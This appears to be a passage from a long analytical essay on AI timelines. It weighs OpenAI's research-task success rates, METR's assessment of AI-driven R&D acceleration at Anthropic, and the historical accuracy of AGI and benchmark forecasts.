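The published success rates partly support him. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the November report that he uses, success on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. Treating these as three-hour and six-hour tasks, and putting METR's kind of curve through them, gives a very rough estimate of the horizons:

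| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 54 minutes | 2 hours 21 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 17 minutes | 19 months |

On these figures, AI improved at real research almost as fast as METR's trend by one standard and hardly at all by the other. The curve became flatter, with *b* falling from 1 to about 0.66, because success rose proportionally more on longer tasks than on shorter ones. Perhaps many short requests fail for reasons mostly unrelated to length, such as missing information or unclear instructions, which a better model does not help much with.

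The 80% row is sensitive to small changes in the data. No group of tasks in this calculation has a success rate near 80%, so the result depends on extending the curve to tasks much shorter than two hours. If success on the two-to-four-hour tasks had been 50% in October instead of 46%, the 80% horizon would be 38 minutes instead of 17. Naam's estimate may be less sensitive, because OpenAI has data on tasks of other lengths, but four months of changes in an 80% horizon are still weak evidence of a long-term growth rate. If the 19-month doubling time did continue, AI would not reach month-long tasks until about 2041.

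### What the company data leave out

"Success" in OpenAI's data means something different from success in METR's tests. For its September report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI used an AI system to judge whether each task had succeeded, and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. It estimated, rather than measured, how long a person would have taken. More than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, so that report's success rates don't measure fully independent work. The November report used an updated method.

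The mix of tasks also changes over time. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), agents succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor training runs and 72% of technical questions, but only 29% of attempts to build environments for training and testing models and 25% of attempts to write code for running them. Suppose a workload consisted only of monitoring and writing such code. If monitoring rose from a quarter to three-quarters of the tasks, the success rate would rise from 38.5% to 65.5% without any improvement in the AI. Researchers who trust a better model may also give it harder problems, which would hide some of its progress. OpenAI warns that changes in what researchers delegate may have affected its figures, so they may overstate or understate progress.

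Another omission is how often people would succeed at the same requests. METR bases its task lengths on the times of people who finished, but some research requests are impossible and others take an expert several attempts. Naam tries to adjust for this. Without a human success rate, it is hard to know whether 80% success is a modest standard for real research or one that many good researchers would miss.

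Google's data cover only one period, so they can't be used to measure growth. Naam uses little data from Anthropic because, he says, it has not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's. He therefore has the least evidence about the company whose reported acceleration most influenced the November forecasts.

### How far METR and the forecasters already agree

METR had already published much of a reply on its time horizons page before Naam wrote. It says there that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do eight hours of a professional's normal work, and that horizons across all economically valuable tasks probably range over several orders of magnitude. If so, a real-work horizon of 16 minutes is consistent with a test horizon of several hours, though it contradicts the view that METR's chart directly measures what AI can do in an office.

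The AI Futures Project had already come to prefer basing its dates on coding uplift, because of what Lifland and colleagues called the "huge weaknesses" of extrapolating time horizons. Naam's figures are therefore a stronger objection to the original *AI 2027* calculations than to the project's current dates. They are still indirectly relevant to the current dates, because an AI that fails at many short requests needs people to check its work, which limits how much time it saves.

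### What would settle the dispute

METR has developed a measure called the *expenditure horizon* that avoids some of these problems. It compares how much an AI and a human researcher must spend, including the cost of experiments, to achieve the same improvement. The AI is better value for small budgets and the human for large ones, and the expenditure horizon is the budget at which they are equal.

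The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR first tried this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that people spend about 16 hours, or $2,500, on each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models then tried to improve on a record from March 2026, with up to $10,000 for each run. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, which would pay for 22 hours of human labour at the rate METR assumed. The best two models made real gains of about 1% and 1.5%.

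That is closer to research than a pass-or-fail test, because the easy improvements had already been made and nobody told the models which ideas to try. But the tests predate GPT-6 Astra, and success in the contest can still be measured with a clock. METR's (2026) September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 combined a cheaper version of the contest with a test of conceptual argument. Together they cover more of what researchers do.

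A company could answer much more of this question with an experiment. Its researchers would write down their next few hundred tasks before deciding who should do them, and the company would assign each one at random to an AI agent or an experienced colleague. Reviewers who did not know which had done the work would then judge whether it was good enough to use. The company would give each new model the same tasks and keep the earlier answers out of its memory and training data. This would provide a human success rate and keep the mix of tasks constant, which are the two most important things missing from OpenAI's figures.

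If the 80% horizon on those tasks doubled every four or five months, Naam would be right about how far AI has to go but wrong about how long it will take. If the horizon took a year or more to double while METR's test horizons kept growing at their present rate, extrapolating from the tests would be a poor way to predict when AI can replace researchers. A few hundred tasks and two or three generations of models might be enough to tell which is happening, and at the present rate of releases that would take about a year.

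## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

As AI gets better at researchers' tasks, it could speed up the research that produces still better AI. Forecasters who expect this feedback to be strong tend to predict AGI in 2027 or 2028, and those who expect it to be weak or to start much later, in the 2030s or beyond.

Suppose AGI were ten years away at the pace of 2024 and 2025. With no speed-up it would arrive in December 2036. The AI Futures Project thinks AI already makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, and if that factor never changed, AGI would arrive in late 2032. If the factor started at 1.7 and doubled every year, the progress made after *t* years, counted in years at the old pace, would be

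progress = 1.7 × (2^*t* − 1) / ln 2

This reaches ten after 2.3 years, in the spring of 2029. So three people can agree exactly on how much progress remains before AGI and still give dates almost eight years apart.

Whether the factor keeps growing depends on two opposing effects. Suppose that doubling AI's research ability makes research *s* times as fast but also uses up the easier ideas, so that the next doubling takes *d* times as much work. Then

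time for the next doubling = time for the last one × *d*/*s*

If *s* is 1.6 and *d* is 1.4, a doubling that takes ten months is followed by one that takes less than nine. If *d* is 2 instead, the next doubling takes twelve and a half months and the acceleration fades. The ratio *d*/*s* plays the same role as *b* in the AI Futures Project's model. A shortage of chips or poor judgment about which experiments to run keeps *s* low.

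Companies also keep adding chips and staff, which can speed up research even when *s* is smaller than *d*. So a measured acceleration does not prove that AI alone could sustain it.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence comes from a single company. METR staff studied how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and published their findings on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, staff surveys and records of its spending on running AI agents. They also interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), they neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.

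Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not have surprised them if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

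METR had considered a large acceleration unlikely beforehand, which counts somewhat in the finding's favour. Research gets harder over time and depends on growing computing power, so a big speed-up would probably need a remarkable increase in something else. Mowshowitz recalls that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

Readers cannot check most of the evidence. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not public, and it removed most of what METR had found most informative. METR could still disclose where a conclusion depended on the removed material. It admits that much of this material could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that the public has to rely on METR's judgment far more than would be ideal.

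Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up the work.

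Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time, and a report of rapid progress might attract investors. But METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free use of their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

### How an index produces a factor of 1.9

The part of the case that outsiders can examine best is the benchmark scores. METR used AECI, which is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI assumes that each model has a single level of ability, *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty, *D*, and that a model's score on a benchmark is roughly

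score = 1 / [1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))]

where *a* sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. It then finds the values that best fit all the scores together. This makes it possible to compare two models that have never taken the same test. The units are arbitrary. On Epoch AI's scale, GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026.

AECI also covers models that Anthropic has not released. Its scores have risen by about 29 points a year since October 2025, which METR estimates is 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had reported a factor of 1.7 when it released Haiku 5.5. According to Infobae, METR's figure is higher because METR included newer, unreleased models.

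The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Because the units are arbitrary, "twice as fast" also depends on how the index spaces easy and hard tasks. If the hardest tasks are closer together in difficulty than their spacing on the index implies, a model that starts solving them has improved less than its score suggests. Brinsa reports that other assumptions about the spread of difficulty gave factors from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, and that METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

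The estimate also depends on which models are included. It fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

AECI may overstate the models' progress at research as a whole because it focuses on easily verified tasks. But METR notes that AECI has sometimes risen more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

### Did Anthropic only catch up with OpenAI?

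METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but several possible causes other than AI remain. One Anthropic employee told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

In a November comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist offers an alternative that is more worrying for anyone who relies on METR's estimate. The blogger points out that the best ECI score across all companies began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which companies train with large amounts of reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Almost all of that acceleration came from OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed no such acceleration until late 2025, when they also began improving about twice as fast.

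The AI agents of 2024 were not good enough to do research, so nobody attributed OpenAI's acceleration to them. nostalgebraist therefore asks why Anthropic's acceleration should have a different cause. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from reasoning training a year later. The two accelerations have not multiplied into a fourfold one, as they would have if a single company had gone through both.

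The combined record of all companies fits this explanation fairly well. According to Epoch AI's September 2026 figures, the best ECI score has grown by about 14 points a year since September 2024. From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, it grew by about 16 points a year. Public models therefore show little sign of a second acceleration across the industry. This explanation would also account for the fall from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR added other companies' models, since some of those companies had sped up earlier.

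Industry totals can also mislead in the other direction, by growing faster when no company has sped up. In May, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* examined the combined revenue of the leading AI companies other than Google. That revenue had grown 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold so far in 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year throughout and Anthropic tenfold, so the total sped up largely because Anthropic had become a bigger part of it.

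Part of Anthropic's acceleration may have been a single jump. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with Claude's help and found that a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, together with growth 1.63 times as fast as before, could explain it quite well. METR had already argued against a jump alone, and the newest unreleased models make a lasting change look more likely. But dprkay suspects that two of those models are early or alternative versions of models Anthropic released, because their dates match. If so, they are not fully independent evidence.

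METR partly agrees with nostalgebraist. It gives other causes a large role in late 2025 and lists Anthropic's unusually slow early growth as a reason its estimate might be too high. They mainly disagree about 2026. If reasoning training explains the whole speedup, Anthropic's scores should keep rising at about their new rate and then slow as the gains run out. If AI is increasingly responsible, Anthropic's scores should rise faster again in 2027, and OpenAI's should speed up for a second time. The increase from 1.7 to 1.9 when METR added newer models is slight evidence of continuing acceleration, but it is far too small, given the confidence interval, to settle the question.

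### From twofold progress to a 1.7-fold effect of AI

Lifland and colleagues combined METR's factor of two with its guess of 80% to get an AI-driven speed-up of about 1.7. Speed-ups multiply, so one natural way to divide them is to give AI 80% of the doubling:

2^0.8 ≈ 1.74

Other causes then contribute 2^0.2, or about 1.15, and 1.74 × 1.15 = 2. Taking 80% of the extra pace by simple addition would give 1.8, so the method hardly matters. The inputs matter much more:

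| Total speed-up | AI causes 40% of it | AI causes 80% of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.11 | 1.23 |
| 2 | 1.32 | 1.74 |
| 3 | 1.55 | 2.41 |

If METR's factor of two is right but reasoning training explains more than half of it, the estimate falls to about 1.3, close to what Greenblatt had expected for this year. The AI Futures Project's figure of 1.7 puts Anthropic five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. At 1.3, the forecasters' main reason for moving their dates to 2027 would largely disappear.

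Lifland and colleagues stress that making progress 1.7 times as fast is a much bigger achievement than making employees 1.7 times as productive. Suppose half of past progress came from adding chips and half from research, and a typical research project takes seven days of people's work and three days of waiting for a model to train. If AI makes the people 1.7 times as productive, the project takes 7.1 days instead of ten. Research is then 1.4 times as fast, but overall progress is only 1.2 times as fast.

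By the same calculation, the productivity gains that Anthropic's staff report are compatible with METR's estimate. In informal Slack polls in October, staff estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average, double their estimate for Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If their seven days of work took a twelfth of the time, the project would take about 3.6 days, making research 2.8 times as fast and overall progress 1.9 times as fast.

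The example's numbers are made up. Staff answered the polls by clicking emoji, and METR treats the results as very weak evidence. Anthropic has acknowledged similar problems with its earlier figures. In the second quarter of 2026, its developers produced eight times as much code as before they had coding agents, but the company called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", The Decoder reports. It also thought the fourfold gain its staff reported for Mythos Preview was somewhat too high.

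In METR's interviews, one researcher said that testing an idea used to take a day or two of work, so some experiments never happened, and that with AI the staff now tested many more. This sort of gain could speed up research without AI making any discoveries of its own. METR learned that most of the benefit still came from AI assisting people, although there were some signs that work done entirely by AI would soon matter more.

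### Anthropic's reports about itself

Anthropic has been giving its own assessments all year, and METR has criticised them for being too reassuring. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report used a small staff survey with coarse, badly framed questions. Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could fully automate that research.

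In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, a private version of the report was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times.

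The figures barely conflict, since 1.97 is below two. METR objected that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", and it concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic then estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 when it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September. The figure of 1.7 for Haiku 5.5 came later. All of these estimates are compatible with METR's range, and a lower bound of 1.5 is consistent with a central estimate of two.

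The exact wording matters because Anthropic's safety policy commits it to watch for a "dramatic acceleration" of research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the policy's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, has read both the review and the policy and thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold. McCandlish promised in early November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stands under the policy.

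### How much research Claude leads

Anthropic also measures automation more directly, by sorting its research tasks according to how much of each one AI does. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, though people still supervise that work. The company used its own models to rate the tasks, so an error in the models' judgment could affect all of these figures.

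This 26% is the share of tasks that Claude leads, while METR's factor of two refers to the pace of progress. Claude could lead a quarter of the tasks without speeding up progress much, if those tasks are routine or people could have done them quickly. It could also double the pace without leading any tasks, by writing the code for everyone's experiments. According to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own, which suggests that most of the tasks Claude leads are not the most important ones.

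Benjamin Todd extended the trend and estimated that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by the middle of 2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. The date depends heavily on the curve's shape. A straight line from 1% in February to 26% in August reaches 90% around December 2027, which matches Todd's estimate, while an S-shaped curve through the same two points reaches it early in 2027. Two points are too few to tell which curve fits better, and both will be wrong if the last tasks are much harder to hand over than the first.

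The OpenAI figures that Naam used instead measure how often AI completes an assigned task. October's success rate on tasks of two to four hours was only 46%, but even that could speed up research if the results are quick enough to check.

Suppose a researcher gives AI a three-hour task, checks the answer for half an hour and does the task personally if the AI has failed. The average time is

0.5 + 0.54 × 3 ≈ 2.1 hours

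The researcher therefore finishes these tasks about 1.4 times as fast. If checking took two hours, the average would be 3.6 hours and using AI would waste time. Naam and METR can both be right about the present, since a company can speed up its research with AI that often fails, but their evidence conflicts about what happens next. For a forecast of fully automated research in 2027 to be right, AI would have to work reliably without anyone checking it. The measure closest to that reliability is OpenAI's 80% horizon, which has grown slowly on Naam's figures.

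### What could stop the feedback

METR looked for anything that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months and found no evidence of a serious obstacle in algorithms, data or computing power, whether for training models or for running experiments. It has limited confidence in this conclusion because its view of the obstacles changed several times as it received more information. This part of the report matters most for the future, but outsiders are least able to judge it because Anthropic redacted the analysis.

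The earlier example shows how computing power for experiments limits the speedup from AI. If AI did the seven days of human work instantly, the training run would still take three days. Research would be 3.3 times as fast as without AI, and overall progress about 2.2 times as fast. A twelvefold gain in productivity already makes overall progress 1.9 times as fast, so even perfect assistants would add little more. To speed up progress much further, the company would need more chips, shorter experiments or better judgment about which ones to run.

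AI could help with all of these, for example by predicting the results of a large experiment from a small one. But there is still little evidence that it has such abilities, and public models failed to design useful evaluations for METR. This weakness may not last, since Kinniment and colleagues concluded that public models were improving rapidly at skills relevant to AI research.

METR's finding that progress has sped up also doesn't measure *s* and *d*. Anthropic added staff and chips throughout the period, which may have offset much of the growing difficulty of research. To estimate how strong the feedback is, someone would need to know how much each improvement in AI sped up research, after allowing for everything else the company added. Anthropic probably has much of the data needed for this. It could also run a cleaner test by giving some research teams only last year's models for a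 few months and comparing how much they achieve per chip with what teams using the newest models achieve.

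## How accurate past forecasts of AI have been

Nobody has yet run an experiment like that, so anyone choosing between 2027 and 2050 as the arrival date for AGI has to rely partly on forecasters' judgment. Since 2022, most groups of forecasters have expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. But everyone who predicted human-level AI by a date that has now passed was too early.

### Early predictions of human-level AI

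In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed a two-month workshop for ten people at Dartmouth College the following summer. They thought a carefully chosen group could make a significant advance on at least one problem, such as getting machines to use language or form concepts. This was optimistic, but they did not predict human-level AI by the end of the summer. Herbert Simon made a much bolder forecast in 1965, writing that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. That is close to what surveys now call full automation of labour, and it had not happened by 1985.

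*How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined a database of 257 predictions about AI since 1950 to find out how typical such errors were. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, and Armstrong reduced each to a single year. The dates often differed by fifty years. About a third were 16 to 25 years after the prediction, which is soon enough to make the forecaster's work seem important but too far off for anyone to check during the forecaster's career. The fifteen predictions that had already failed had a similar spread of dates.

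Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts' forecasts looked just like non-experts', rests on a spreadsheet error. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the published data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each person reached a date, so an expert who gave an argument instead of an intuition could count as a non-expert. Ray Kurzweil and several others appeared in both groups.

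Both authors accept the correction. When Armstrong sorted the forecasts by occupation, 54% of AGI researchers' dates were 10 to 25 years away, compared with 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else. These figures don't show which group was most accurate. AGI researchers may have chosen their field because they already expected AGI soon.

The database also over-represents people bold enough to publish a date. When Donald Michie surveyed computer scientists in the 1970s, most thought human-level AI would not arrive by 2014. Armstrong and Sotala appear to have counted his survey as a single prediction, although it included far more people than had made famous public forecasts at the time. Computer scientists as a group may have been much less rash than the best-known among them.

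In the AI Impacts surveys, the expected wait for AI has more than halved since 2016, so the common joke that AI is always twenty years away does not describe recent forecasts well.

Armstrong and Sotala's better reason for distrusting AGI forecasts is that people become good at judgments they make often and can check quickly, and AGI forecasters can't check theirs. They also thought people could predict the results of steady work fairly well, but not the arrival of new ideas. As an example, they said nobody could predict when the Riemann hypothesis would be solved.

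### Forecasts since 2020

A follow-up by Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, concluded that models do better than expert judgment. But a single bad number can ruin a model, as happened with Ajeya Cotra's 2020 estimate of the computation needed for human-level AI. A reader's comment under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes Scott Alexander's review of what went wrong. Cotra was close on how much companies would spend and how much computation a dollar would buy. But she expected algorithms to become 30% more efficient each year, and the true figure was about 200%. Over six years, that makes a difference of

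3⁶ / 1.3⁶ ≈ 150

so she would have underestimated the effect of better algorithms about 150-fold.

Most participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament also underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters did so by the widest margin. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the institute's review of the 38 questions it has been able to settle, shows that language models scored much higher than participants expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Published AI researchers made similar mistakes. In 2022 they thought AI would not be able to write simple Python code until about 2027, according to 80,000 Hours, but it could do so by 2024 at the latest.

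The broadest recent comparison of AI forecasts with outcomes is Todd's (2026) *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In October he looked back over 18 months and compared what had happened with forecasts by superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders, the public and himself. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and that AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Only company leaders were generally too optimistic, and only slightly. Developments they predicted within six months usually took six to 18 months.

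The table combines some of his examples with results from a survey that asked people around the start of 2025 what AI would achieve that year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives most of those results. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, SWE-bench Verified and LiveCodeBench Pro test programming, and Cybench tests hacking. Revenue is annualised.

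| Forecaster | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Todd | FrontierMath: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd | LiveCodeBench Pro: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic together: revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July |
| Survey on 2025 | FrontierMath: 40% by the end of 2025 | 40.7% |
| Survey on 2025 | Cybench: 62% by the end of 2025 | 82% |
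| Survey on 2025 | SWE-bench Verified: 88% by the end of 2025 | 81% |

Todd made his FrontierMath forecast in August 2025 as a member of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, and he was more optimistic than most of its members. Yet the people who answered the survey months earlier expected a higher score by the end of 2025 than he expected by the end of 2026, and they were almost exactly right. "Almost everyone" in his title is too strong, because at least one group was well calibrated on some questions and too optimistic on SWE-bench.

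The largest error was about mathematics. In the December 2024 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI claimed to have solved one in September 2026, though nobody had fully verified that result when Todd wrote, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. A human mathematician worked on that proof, so it might not strictly count, but the researchers' forecast was clearly decades too late. Todd had given only a 7% chance that AI would solve such a problem by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few who had predicted such progress, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

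Todd thinks he went wrong partly because he couldn't tell in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel seems to have been even more cautious when it forecast METR's 80% time horizon for the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the institute reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public.

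Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 in eight months implies a doubling about every seven months, the average rate since 2019. A doubling every four months would give about 6.4 hours, close to Todd's own forecast of six. Mythos Preview's result, which METR published on 8 May, passed the public's forecast and came close to the other two with more than seven months left. (Superforecasters were no longer the slowest group here. They expected eight-hour tasks by 2028, two years before the experts did.)

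Todd's conclusion that he was too cautious helps his reputation, because critics of his March 2025 case for AGI by 2030 accused him of repeating company hype. He also chose which forecasts to discuss. In his favour, he gives exact figures for his own worst errors and admits that his forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may be too high.

His ranking of the groups is less certain than the individual results. Superforecasters and experts answered the same panel questions with numbers, while company leaders mostly made looser predictions in interviews and essays. A reader who interprets "within six months" generously will rank the leaders higher.

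### How AI 2027 has done so far

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), AI Futures Project's review of its own *AI 2027* scenario, estimated that measurable items were progressing overall at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and judged most of the other predictions to be on schedule. At 65% of the pace, the 21 months from the scenario's publication in April 2025 to January 2027 would take about 32 months, and its rapid progress from automated coding to superintelligence would begin around the end of 2027. AI Futures Project moved that start to mid-2028 because it expected growth in computing power and staff to slow.

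The average combines very different results. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion in 2025, slightly above the $18 billion in the scenario. But the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 72% to 74.5% by mid-2025, compared with 85% in the scenario. The forecast of AI's effect on the speed of software research scored worst. One of the graders said in a reply on the blog Second Thoughts that this was mainly because they had since lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping when they wrote the scenario.

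The overall figure of 65% also depends on how the forecasters combined the items. The 15 individual predictions had an average pace of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven were about computing power, so the forecasters averaged by category to keep that subject from dominating. Progress on time horizons was slightly ahead of a typical run of their original model, but only 66% of the pace on their published graph, which contained an error. The 65% is a reasonable summary, but other choices would have made the scenario look more accurate, and the forecasters graded their own predictions.

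The pace seems to have risen since then. By October, Todd estimated it at 70–90%. The scenario projected that the largest AI company would have $38 billion in annualised revenue in September 2026, when Anthropic had about $65 billion.

In a 2021 post, before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo also described how AI might develop up to 2026. Astral Codex Ten calls the post a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the first four years. That praise comes from a co-author of *AI 2027*, and people remember the 2021 post partly because it turned out well. Still, few others wrote anything so detailed so early.

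Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted AGI by 2027 in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of his main predictions as on track, four as still undecided, and one as wrong, which was that openly available models would fall behind.

### What company leaders gain from early dates

Company leaders do surprisingly well in Todd's comparison, given that several of their best-known predictions have failed. In March 2025 Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. *Yes AI continues to make rapid progress* estimates the share at about 40% of all code and 20–25% of the code that companies put into use.

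The anonymous AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five public predictions by August, and only one had come true. The four failures included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. This is a very small sample, and the site deliberately chooses the loudest predictions. Its verdict on Altman's prediction is also debatable, because Das, Shinde and Aryan wrote in *AI in 2026* (January 2026) that agents had "quietly entered the workforce".

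Predicting that AGI will arrive soon can help a company raise money, because investors pay more for a share in something that seems about to transform the economy. It can also help with hiring, since many researchers want to work wherever AGI will be built. Company leaders may also sincerely predict AGI too early, because people who think it is close are more likely to start or run a company trying to build it.

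The effect on regulation is harder to predict. A government that expects AGI next year might impose strict safety rules, or it might decide that its AI companies are too important to restrain. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus argues that in the United States, predictions that AGI would come soon did more to help the companies. He says that even independent critics who warned that AGI was near gave the companies free publicity and encouraged the White House to treat language models as vital to the nation.

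Company leaders can also benefit from predicting slower change. In August 2026 Altman said that "we've all been too ambitious on timelines" because the economy has so much inertia, according to Asianet Newsable's *Sam Altman Admits Getting AI's Timeline Wrong*. OpenAI's revenue had just grown by 18% in a quarter in which Anthropic's doubled, so slow-moving customers were a convenient explanation for OpenAI's slower growth. The companies have also sometimes underestimated their growth. Anthropic was projecting revenue of $34.5 billion for 2027, according to a comment under *The case for AGI by 2030*, but its annualised revenue had reached roughly twice that by September 2026.

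The best reason to listen to these leaders is that they see new models months before anyone else. That helps them predict what AI will do next spring, but helps much less in predicting whether anyone will have solved continual learning by 2029. Early access is most useful over roughly the 18 months Todd describes, so the leaders' record supports their forecasts for 2027 better than their forecasts for later years.

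### From benchmark scores to AGI

None of these results shows that anyone can predict when AGI will arrive, because no prediction of its date has ever come true. Until AGI arrives, the only forecasts that can be proven wrong are those that were too early, even if most forecasters expect AGI too late. Simon's forecast failed once 1985 had passed, but a forecast of 2060 can be proven too late only if AGI arrives sooner. If AGI came in 2029, hundreds of researchers who had named later dates would turn out to be wrong.

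The size of the errors in benchmark forecasts may be a poor guide to correcting AGI forecasts. Todd had expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97% in 2030, and they reached 94% in about a fifth of the expected time. If the panel's 24-year wait for AGI shrank by the same factor, its date would move from 2050 to about 2031. But AI may have solved those problems without many of the abilities that forecasters thought it would need. If so, the high scores are weaker evidence of AGI than people once expected, and this correction is far too large.

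The errors are not independent either. Many of the tests measure programming or mathematics, and scores on all of them rose quickly after companies began training models to reason. A forecaster who underestimated that development would have predicted too little progress on every question, and those errors would mostly have the same cause.

Forecasts of what AI would do to jobs have often erred in the other direction. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted that AI would make radiologists obsolete within five years. In an interview quoted in Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), he gives two reasons why it did not. Faster and cheaper interpretation led hospitals to do more scans, so they still needed radiologists. He had also based his idea of the job on a former student who read scans all day and avoided talking to people. Hinton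 now counts about a hundred approved AI systems for reading scans, so his forecast was much more accurate about the technology than about its effect on radiologists' jobs.

Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, makes the same distinction for AI in general. He argues that people who predicted rapid improvement have been right, but that the transformation of the world many of them also predicted has not happened. Todd was right on both counts, because he also expected most of the economy to carry on much as before.

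Hinton's mistake was about what the job involved. The panel's definition of AGI covers every office job, so a forecaster has to know what those jobs involve as well as how fast AI is improving.

### Earlier, later and earlier again

Forecasters have changed direction twice since 2023. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks 15 forecasters, including Metaculus and FutureSearch itself, who have predicted when AI will be able to do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. FutureSearch admits that this definition only loosely fits what some of them predicted. Most of the 15 forecasters moved their dates earlier between 2023 and early 2025. During 2025 Kokotajlo, Lifland, Amodei, Metaculus and Peter Wildeford all moved theirs later, and only Todd moved his earlier. Everyone who changed their date between January and April 2026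 moved it earlier.

The view that AGI was far off was popular at the end of 2025 but soon lost support. In January 2026, Das and colleagues wrote that AGI was "still a long way ahead" and cited Andrej Karpathy and Demis Hassabis as saying it could be a decade away. By October, Hassabis expected it in two or three years.

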